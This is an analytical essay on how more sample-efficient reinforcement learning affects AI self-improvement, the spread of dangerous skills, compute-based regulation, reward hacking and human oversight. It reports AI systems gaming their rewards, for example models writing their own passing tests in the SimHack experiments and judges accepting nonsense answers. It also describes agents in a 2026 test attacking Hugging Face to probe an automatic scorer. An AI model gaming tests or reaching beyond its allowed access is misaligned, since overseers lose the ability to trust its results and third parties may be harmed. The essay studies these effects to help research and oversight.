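Some experience takes a long time to gather, however cheap computation becomes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and thereby surpass people. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. They point out that trials of a new drug take time, even if AI helped design it. They suggest that this delay "may provide a natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself.

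Better sample efficiency would reduce the delay caused by slow real-world trials but not eliminate it. If developing a drug takes eight rounds of trials and each lasts two years, it takes 16 years in total. A learner that needed only two rounds would finish in four years, but even the most sample-efficient learner would need at least one round, which takes two years.

The brake also does little to slow the learning of skills that an agent can practise on a computer. Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker. Research on learning algorithms is more like this than like a drug trial, although large experiments still take time and a lot of computation.

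Agents may also be able to avoid some physical trials. Silver and Sutton recommend giving an agent a model of the world so that it can predict the results of its actions before acting. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft this way. Simulating a human body well enough to replace a drug trial would be much harder, so the need for physical trials probably slows progress most in medicine and least in software.

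### Practice data that doesn't exist

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a fast learner would still get stuck because it would have nothing to learn from. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed believes that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would get better at tests but not much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

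Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. Programmers have left a huge public record of their work, which helps explain why models are so good at programming. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but little record of people doing them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude, for instance, writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

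In Tucker and colleagues' model, efficiency multiplies the data a learner has, so with no data even an enormous gain achieves nothing. Reed considers two ways around this:

- *Simulation.* AI systems could create their own practice tasks. Reed replies that they would have no reliable way to tell whether they were improving. Even in programming, people who maintain software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults. A simulation of a market would also need to include what customers want, which may not be known to anyone until they have a product to choose.
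- *Learning on the job.* AI researchers could design an algorithm that learns so quickly that it needs no practice before release. Reed doubts that they could tell a good algorithm of this kind from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on.

Reed admits that his argument is partly a guess, and the step to zero data is its weakest part. A pre-trained model that has never negotiated a contract has still read about contracts, people and money, and some of that will help. People also do things for the first time without any record of how others did them. Researchers already test learning algorithms on games that the algorithms have never seen. Good results on these games may not carry over to running a company, but they give researchers some basis for comparing the algorithms.

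Reed's argument is strongest as a claim about how far a model can get by training only in a data centre. Once a company has a few customers, it has some real-world data to learn from, and sample efficiency becomes very valuable. An agent that could learn to negotiate from 50 deals would need far less real-world use than one that needed 5,000. His argument also gives little reassurance about the skills most like programming, such as breaking into computer systems, because models can get plenty of practice at them.

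### AI that improves its own training

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If they found a more sample-efficient way to learn, models trained that way might go on to find a better one. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this kind of loop would keep speeding up progress without any increase in human researchers or chips. It happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

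(return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have been tripling every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They estimate the capability gain at 6.5 points on the index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points. The loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

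Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If that gain came from a rise of 16 points on the index, each point raised productivity by about 9% (ln 4 / 16). The three numbers then multiply to 0.56, well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found that productivity had multiplied by 1.4 to 2, which would be 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising as models become able to do more of the research.

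The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Besides the threefold estimate, Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold per year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The figures support their view that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but give little basis for confidence about the next few years.

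Efficiency in this calculation means compute efficiency. Data is a separate input that may run short, and researchers disagree about how serious a shortage would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that most progress in algorithms came from methods that get more out of the same data, and another that most of it came from better data. If data does become the bottleneck, saving computation will bring much less progress than saving samples.

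Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in skills that a computer can check, such as mathematics and optimising code. Better sample efficiency could extend this progress to skills with little practice data. A system built to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets a model learn from very little data and update its weights while in use. But they suspect that AI systems will be worse at making this kind of breakthrough than at making small, measurable improvements.

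Needing fewer trials could also speed up each cycle of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model of this loop that includes the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. Where trials are slow, needing fewer would shorten that delay, so progress would be faster even if each improvement were no larger.

The forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite don't treat sample efficiency separately. In a 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a better algorithm counts like more chips. This measure works well while there is plenty of experience to train on, but it can hide a shortage of experience. In *AI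 2027*, a widely read scenario, AI systems surpass the best people at every cognitive task within a year of fully automating programming, as Reed describes it. To do so, they would need either practice data in every field or a very large gain in sample efficiency.

### How skills spread to smaller developers

A more efficient method helps developers of every size once it is public. Suppose a dangerous skill takes ten million trials to learn with today's methods, and a large developer can run one million trials, a medium one 50,000 and a small one 2,000. The table shows how many trials with today's methods each budget would equal after a gain in efficiency.

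| Gain in efficiency | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 times | 10 million | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 times | 200 million | 10 million | 400,000 |
| 5,000 times | 5 billion | 250 million | 10 million |

The large developer acquires the skill after a tenfold gain, the medium one after a 200-fold gain and the small one after a 5,000-fold gain. This spread of the same skill to smaller developers is the access effect. By the time the small developer has the skill, the large one can do much more with its own budget, which is the performance effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* concludes that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that many others will be able to reproduce them later.

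The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The performance effect weakens when a skill has a maximum level of performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer now has almost no advantage in that task.

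The time between the first developer and the next depends on how quickly efficiency improves. If one developer's budget is R times another's, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the smaller one is behind by

log R / log g years

The large developer in the example has 20 times the budget of the medium one. If efficiency triples every year, the medium developer matches the large one's current ability after about 2.7 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, this takes 1.3 years. Faster progress in efficiency therefore leaves less time to prepare for the spread of a skill after it first appears.

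Large developers have been increasing their budgets and keeping more of their methods secret, which lengthens the real delay relative to this estimate. But some companies publish the weights of their models, which shortens the delay by letting others skip most of the training. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by four months, which suggests that this effect is large.

Sample efficiency is especially useful to someone who starts from an open model. A small group can't pay for pre-training, but it could download a model and use RL to add a skill that the original developer left out. The fewer trials this takes, the more groups can do it. Better sample efficiency would also help a hospital with a few hundred records of a rare disease train its own useful system.

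### Rules based on training computation

Several governments have used training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order set a similar threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Such thresholds are appealing because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can identify the few companies capable of them without burdening everyone else (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

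A gain in sample efficiency could take a dangerous model below the threshold, but only if it also saves computation. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 operations and RL takes another 4 × 10^24, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If a new method needs a tenth of the rollouts and each takes the same computation, the total falls to 8.4 × 10^24. The model is just as capable, but the presumption no longer applies. If the method instead saves rollouts by training on each one many more times, the total may stay above the threshold or even rise.

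The European Commission can still cover such a model by designating it on the basis of its capabilities, and the Act requires the Commission to keep the criteria up to date. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators can't examine every model closely. Some dangerous models may also be far too small to reach any threshold of this kind. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

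Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a related weakness in rules that focus on testing a model before release. Users can make a model more capable after release by giving it better tools or more time to think, and a model that keeps learning could change further. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. If RL needs fewer samples, that test has to include more retraining by people with small budgets.

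### Does it matter if powerful AI comes sooner?

Early arrival is worrying mainly because people would have less time to prepare. Research on how to control AI systems takes years, and so do new laws. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden increase in capabilities would leave less time for both technical and social safeguards, and could turn a small technical lead into a large gap in power between companies or countries.

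One reply is that societies adapt to a technology largely by using it, so a delay helps little if nobody uses the time. On this view, the pace of progress matters more than the date a capability arrives. Suppose an AI system that can find minor security flaws appears three years before one that can attack a power grid. Defenders would still have three years between the two systems if better sample efficiency brought both forward by a year, but only two years if it brought forward just the second. A method that suddenly made long, expensive tasks trainable could shorten the gap in this way, because a skill might go from unaffordable to cheap to train without a long period of weaker systems in between.

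Defenders can also use AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that leading developers could use their advantage to find security flaws before less capable models can exploit them. This seems promising for software, if people install the fixes in time. It is less promising in biology, where a better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one has helped to create. Goemans and colleagues likewise treat society's resilience as a complement to rules on AI developers, which is more realistic than expecting adaptation alone to be enough.

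Reed gives a more hopeful reason to expect that people will have time to adapt. If AI systems can master most jobs only by doing them, they will have to work in thousands of ordinary businesses first, and everyone will see them improve. Better sample efficiency gives people less warning, because a system that learns from 50 deals makes far fewer mistakes in public than one that needs 5,000.

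## Would a faster learner exploit a flawed reward sooner?

If trainers reward a negotiating agent for every signed contract, it may learn to sign bad ones, and a faster learner could do so sooner. But a faster learner goes through fewer trials, so it is less likely to come across a flaw that takes luck to find. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how often the flaw turns up and how many times exploiting it has to succeed before the learner adopts the behavior.

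### A model that writes its own tests

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentions a function called run_tests() that will check the model's solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own run_tests(), which the training program will run instead. If that version accepts any solution, the model gets full reward for code that doesn't work.

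A model may fake tests only rarely at first. But each success is rewarded, which makes the trick more likely next time, and eventually most of its rollouts may contain fake tests. Reward is then a poor measure of whether the model can program. In an experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format. Its reward grew 4.7-fold, but its accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Anyone who measured sample efficiency by reward alone would have mistaken the rise in reward for fast learning.

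Designers usually deal with such flaws by watching what the agent does and editing the reward by hand. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. They show that human preferences can help repair a flawed reward. Repairs take time, and designers have less of it when the agent learns quickly.

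### Moving away from the starting policy

The flaws in RLHF are usually less clear-cut than a fake test. A reward model judges most answers reasonably well but overrates some, and training pushes the policy towards those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects answer quality. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers, then used RL to train a language model towards the smaller models' scores.

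To measure how far training had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained policy gives

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives it. If training has changed nothing, the KL divergence is 0. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in eight, it is ln 8, or about 2.1. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward from RL follows

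R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but it fits well further out.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4. True reward peaks where the slope of the curve, a − b − b ln d, is zero. This happens at ln d = 1.5, or d ≈ 4.5, where the gain is about 1.8. The gain falls back to zero at ln d = a/b = 2.5, or d ≈ 12.2, and beyond that the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. The score from the small reward model keeps rising, so the training curve doesn't show the decline.

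Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for this shape. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus random error, training partly selects for answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. In the simplest case, where errors account for a third of the variance in scores, only two thirds of any predicted gain is real. This would slow improvement but never reverse it. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra words long after they stop helping.

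### The same decline in fewer episodes

The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula. In the experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose learner A moves one unit of d every 1,000 episodes, learner B moves three times as fast, and both follow the curve above.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
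|---|---|---|
| Episodes until true reward peaks | 4,480 | 1,490 |
| Episodes until the gain is back to zero | 12,180 | 4,060 |
| Gain in true reward after 5,000 episodes | 1.8 | −1.2 |

In an equal-ability comparison, both learners are stopped at the peak, where they perform equally well, though B gets there sooner. In an equal-budget comparison, after 5,000 episodes, A is close to its best and B is worse than when it started. Staff also have less time to react to B's decline. If they review a batch of answers every 500 episodes, they get about 15 reviews of A between the peak and zero, but five of B.

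Developers can avoid much of this problem by scheduling reviews according to how far the policy has moved, which they can estimate during training as KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence also limits this movement, although in these experiments it had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early. The danger is greatest for a developer who switches to a more efficient algorithm but keeps the old training schedule.

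The example also assumes that both learners follow the same curve, which two different algorithms may not do. Gao and colleagues compared RL with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n peaked and declined at much smaller values of d than RL did, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the reward model's score, though RL reached a higher peak. A new algorithm could follow a different curve and might do more or less damage by the time it reaches a given score.

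In these experiments, a more capable policy did not start to decline sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and its KL divergence grew less with each training step. However, the experiments compared only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues caution that the law may not hold for systems that can.

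### Later tests of the law

The formula also works for methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgement in place of the true reward and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Neither of these studies gives a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

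√min(K, ln M)

Moving the policy further helps until K is about as large as ln M. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to tell good answers from bad ones, and further training risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak grows with the number of comparisons, M, by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger reward model standing in for people. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern that extra data helps less and less. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 25%.

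In the mathematical model behind the rule, this limit holds for any policy, however it learns. A more efficient policy learner would reach the limit in fewer episodes but could not raise it. The evidence for actual RL is indirect, because Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed collection instead of training a policy.

### Flaws that turn up once in 100,000 episodes

These laws describe errors that training reaches gradually. A loophole in a test suite can be different, because a model may almost never try it. If a hack turns up by chance with probability p in each episode, the probability of meeting it at least once in N episodes is

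1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each episode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the hack. In a run of 1,000,000 episodes, the hack will occur about ten times on average, and fewer than one such run in 20,000 will miss it. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the chance that it occurs at all is only about 10%. If a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency shortens training from a million episodes to 10,000, most runs will therefore finish without finding the hack.

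But a learner that finds a hack must still succeed with it enough times to adopt it. A slow learner may need hundreds of successes, while an efficient one may need only a few. The table shows the chance that a hack succeeds often enough to be adopted, assuming that its frequency stays constant until then.

| Learner | Episodes | Successes needed | Hack occurs 1 in 100,000 times | Hack occurs 1 in 1,000 times |
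|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, adopts a hack at once | 1,000,000 | 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Slow, needs repetition | 1,000,000 | 300 | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Efficient, adopts a hack at once | 10,000 | 1 | 10% | almost 100% |
| Efficient, needs a little repetition | 10,000 | 3 | 0.02% | 99.7% |
| Efficient at the intended skill only | 10,000 | 300 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The argument that the efficient learner is safer assumes that the slow learner adopts a hack after a single success. If the slow learner instead needs 300 successes, it won't adopt the rare hack, which it encounters only about ten times. An efficient learner that needs only one success would then be more dangerous, even though it encounters the hack far less often.

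The result is different for a more common hack, such as one that occurs once in 1,000 episodes. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency divides both the length of training and the number of successes needed to learn the hack by 100, the AI learns the hack with or without the gain. Shorter training prevents this only if the AI has become faster at learning the intended skill but not at learning hacks.

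All of this assumes that both learners train until they reach equal ability. If they instead train for the same number of episodes, the efficient learner also gets a million. It then encounters even the rare hack about ten times, so if three successes are enough to learn the hack, it will almost always learn it.

### How many successes does a hack need?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether its answers were correct. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, including a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A trick of this kind was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold.

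The model almost never tried these tricks without being trained to use them. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers, or about 1 in 9,000, contained any of the 14 tricks that Lyu and colleagues looked for. At that rate, a training run of 76,800 answers would include about eight such answers, and runs that started from this model showed no hacking. To study how hacking develops, the researchers first had to train the model to use the tricks more often. Their experiments therefore support the second row of the table, in which a learner encounters a hack several times without adopting it.

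They could also predict which trick would take hold first by multiplying how often the policy produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest product was first. Doubling this product roughly halved the time before a trick took hold. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only six runs, so knowing that a loophole exists is much less useful than also knowing how often the model tries it.

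Other algorithms may need a quite different number of successes. GRPO normally discards its rollouts after use, but a learner that replays stored experience, like BBF, could train on one lucky success many times. A method like GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, might pick up a trick from a single attempt, but it would have to write the trick into the prompt, where people could read it. Sample efficiency therefore seems most worrying when it comes from replay, because one success can have a large effect without leaving a readable trace.

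An efficient learner may also have less to gain from hacking. In GRPO, a success counts for more when other attempts at the same problem fail. If a fraction q of the attempts in a group of eight earn a reward, each of those attempts gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When the judge accepts 20% of attempts, a successful hack has an advantage of 1.9. When it accepts 64%, the advantage is 0.7, because honest answers usually succeed too. Lyu and colleagues found that hacks took hold only on hard problems. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, which could explain part of the difference, but the mechanism makes sense. A learner that quickly masters the honest method spends less time in the stage where cheating has the largest advantage. Developers may bring that stage back by introducing harder problems as the model improves.

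### Experiments that come close to testing speed

We have found no study that varies sample efficiency and compares hacking between models of equal ability. Deng and colleagues come closest. Across 325 training runs on the programming problems described above, they varied the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate, problem order and model size. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain a hack.

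More rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier. They also helped Bansal and colleagues' model learn more from each problem, so if a sample is a distinct problem, the model may hack sooner in the more sample-efficient setting. If a sample is a rollout, the result is less clear. With the same number of problems in each step, 64 rollouts per problem requires four times as many rollouts as 16, so hacking could begin after fewer steps but more rollouts.

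The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Starting with easy problems is a common way to speed up learning, but in these experiments it led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions remain to compete with hacks. This fits the finding that hacks take hold on hard problems.

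However, faster learning and faster hacking don't always go together. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking from a few runs that used less compute, and used it to choose four new orderings of the same training problems. With these orderings, real training ran almost twice as long before hacking became dominant. Before that point, the models also wrote correct, honest code 4.7% more often in relative terms. Better training choices can therefore delay hacking without making the model worse at programming.

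The time before hacking begins also depends on the type of flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it varied substantially between the different biases planted in the reward. A single figure for how much sooner a fast learner hacks would probably not apply to every flaw.

### Learners that look for flaws

The calculations for rare hacks assume that a learner finds them by luck. If its exploration makes a particular hack 100 times as likely, the learner finds it once in 1,000 episodes instead of once in 100,000. In a run of 10,000 episodes, it then finds the hack about ten times, as many as in the million-episode run at the original rate, so the shorter run no longer offers any protection.

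Some methods learn from fewer samples by exploring in a more directed way, such as trying actions whose results are uncertain, and this could uncover a bug in a game. But efficiency doesn't require bold exploration. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) found that hacking began suddenly in 34% of cases with A3C, an algorithm that explored aggressively, compared with 24% on average. With SAC, which changes its policy more cautiously, hacking usually began gradually. SAC also reuses stored experience and generally needs fewer samples than A3C, so here hacking came with more warning under the more efficient algorithm. In a separate experiment, frequent rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, and frequent rewards usually speed up learning too. These are correlations and averages from particular tasks, so they are weak evidence about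 RL in general.

Language models can also explore by reasoning about how the scoring works, so random chance is a poor guide to how soon they will find a flaw. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

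The incident happened during a test, and METR did not investigate related incidents in training, so its findings don't explain how the agents came to behave this way. But agents that study a scorer so persistently could find a loophole that random trial and error would almost never reach. For such agents, a short training run is much weaker protection than one would expect from the 10% figure.

### When hacking spreads beyond the task

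A fake test on a practice problem does little harm by itself, but a model rewarded for cheating in training may also behave badly elsewhere. Deng and colleagues, citing Anthropic research, say that hacking learned in training may lead to harmful actions after release. An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), also links reward hacking to broader misalignment. That study and METR's investigation give reasons to take hacking seriously, but neither varied sample efficiency, so they don't show whether a faster learner would be worse.

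Whether the faster learner is safer may depend on how reward hacking causes wider misbehaviour. Suppose a slow learner trains for 1,000,000 episodes and an efficient one for 10,000, and each cheats in every episode after the first tenth of its training. The slow learner is then rewarded for cheating 900,000 times and the efficient one 9,000 times. The efficient learner is much safer if the damage depends on the number of rewarded hacks, but the two may end up equally bad if it depends on how thoroughly each has learned to cheat.

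Researchers could test this with the programming problems that Deng and colleagues used. They would train two copies of the same model, using algorithms that need different numbers of rollouts to learn to write correct code. Once both copies solved the same share of problems honestly, they would compare how often each one hacked and how each behaved on unrelated tasks. Repeating the comparison after equal numbers of rollouts would show how much of any difference came from the extra training that an efficient algorithm allows.

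## Would each human judgement count for more?

Careful human judgements take so long that trainers often settle for rewards a system can exploit. If systems could learn from fewer judgements, people could spend more time on each one or judge a larger share of what a system does.

### Cleaning an office

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. That inspection would take too long to repeat after every training episode, so trainers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then earn full reward by pushing the mess under a rug. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervising a system well when people can check only a little of its work.

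Amodei and colleagues suggest showing the agent its true reward on only a few episodes and letting it work out which quick checks predict that reward, so that it could use those checks to learn from the other episodes. If a cleaning robot hid dirt under a rug, the amount of visible dirt would become a worse predictor of its true reward. The robot would therefore have no reason to hide the dirt, provided that the real inspections include looking under the rug. As a first experiment, they propose giving a simple agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes and seeing whether it learns nearly as fast as usual.

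They also mention a more direct solution, which is to have a person assign the reward for every episode. This would be possible if the agent learned from few enough episodes. The trainers would then not need a reward model or a quick check, so the agent couldn't exploit errors in either, though it might still fool the person.

People can judge a larger share of an agent's episodes if the agent needs fewer episodes to learn, but not if its reward model merely needs fewer labels. If an agent needs a million episodes and people have time to judge 2,000, they see one in 500, and a reward model has to score the rest. If the agent needs only 2,000 episodes, people can judge all of them. Making the reward model ten times as label-efficient may improve its scores, but if the agent still needs a million episodes, people still see only one in 500.

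### Teaching a backflip in an hour

In 2016, RL systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to reward directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) were the first to show that a reward model could reduce the human feedback such systems needed to a practical amount. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds on average. The reward model learned from these choices while the agent was training, and the agent never received the task's real reward.

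With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robot tasks. The Atari games were harder: with 5,500 comparisons per game, agents matched or beat ordinary RL on some of the seven, but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a reward for that skill is hard to write by hand. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

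Atari programs have since become so efficient that a person could watch all of their training. EfficientZero learned from about two hours of play, or roughly 4,800 clips of 1.5 seconds. Showing a person every clip once, in pairs, would take about 2,400 comparisons, fewer than half as many as Christiano and colleagues used. But EfficientZero learned from the game's exact score, and it might need more play if it had to learn from people's choices.

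The timing of the feedback also mattered. In tests with simulated raters, the reward model captured only part of the goal when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept repeating the same volley. Comparisons made during training can correct such behaviour once it appears.

### Asking more informative questions

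For language models, earlier methods of choosing informative comparisons had reduced the number of labels two- to fivefold. A Google DeepMind team reports a reduction of more than tenfold. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared their algorithm with offline RLHF, in which the original language model writes all the answers for raters to compare and training starts only when the labels are complete. Their algorithm learns as the labels arrive. It works through the prompts in batches of 64:

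1. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The algorithm chooses two of the 16 and asks a rater which is better.
3. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
4. The language model learns from the updated reward model's scores, using these prompts and another 64 that raters never see.

In the last step, training makes an answer more or less likely according to the signal

p − 1/2 + ε

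where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers this answer to the other one in the pair. The small positive number ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other, the signals without a nudge are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages the better answer more than it discourages the worse one. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse without slowing learning down.

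To choose the two answers, the algorithm has to estimate how uncertain the reward model is. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network starts with different random weights and predicts the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to another. The algorithm checks all 120 pairs of the 16 answers and picks the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most.

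If every network predicts 50%, the variance is zero. The answers are probably about equally good, so a label would teach the reward model little. If half the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will help show which half is right. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

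### Tenfold and 1,000-fold

Asghari and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, using 200,000 training prompts. They measured how often a rater would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm did as well as offline RLHF with 200,000, so the comparison is between models of equal ability. The new algorithm also didn't need to generate more text. It generates 32 answers per label and offline RLHF generates about four, which gives totals of about 640,000 and 800,000 answers.

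Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate of each method after n labels to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between the methods. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000-fold. On these curves, the gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the new algorithm and b₂ to offline RLHF. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be only about 230. The tenfold result is therefore much firmer than the 1,000-fold one.

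A more serious limitation is that no people took part. A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from real human feedback, made all the choices during training and then judged the results. If the simulator overrates answers with a confident tone, the new algorithm might learn to sound confident from a tenth as many labels, and its score would improve. The experiment can reveal the small reward model's errors in copying the simulator, but not the simulator's own errors.

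Real labels are also less consistent than simulated ones. On most Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked about as well as simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer simulated labels. If both methods compared by Asghari and colleagues lost this much with real raters, the tenfold ratio between them would stay the same, but it would shrink if careless labels did more harm to the method that uses fewer labels.

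Asghari and colleagues write that efficient exploration should be "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that more informative data speeds up learning, both of new abilities and of the human preferences that should guide their use. Their experiment measures only how highly the simulator rates the answers, so it gives little evidence about safety. It does show that people could spend much less time on routine comparisons, which would matter for safety if they spent the time saved on harder ones.

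### Ten minutes instead of one

If 200,000 labels take a minute each, raters spend 3,333 hours on them. If label efficiency improved tenfold, a developer could use those hours in several ways.

| Plan | Labels | Time per label | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 200,000 | 1 minute | 3,333 |
| Save money | 20,000 | 1 minute | 333 |
| Take more care | 20,000 | 10 minutes | 3,333 |
| Train further | 200,000 | 1 minute | 3,333 |

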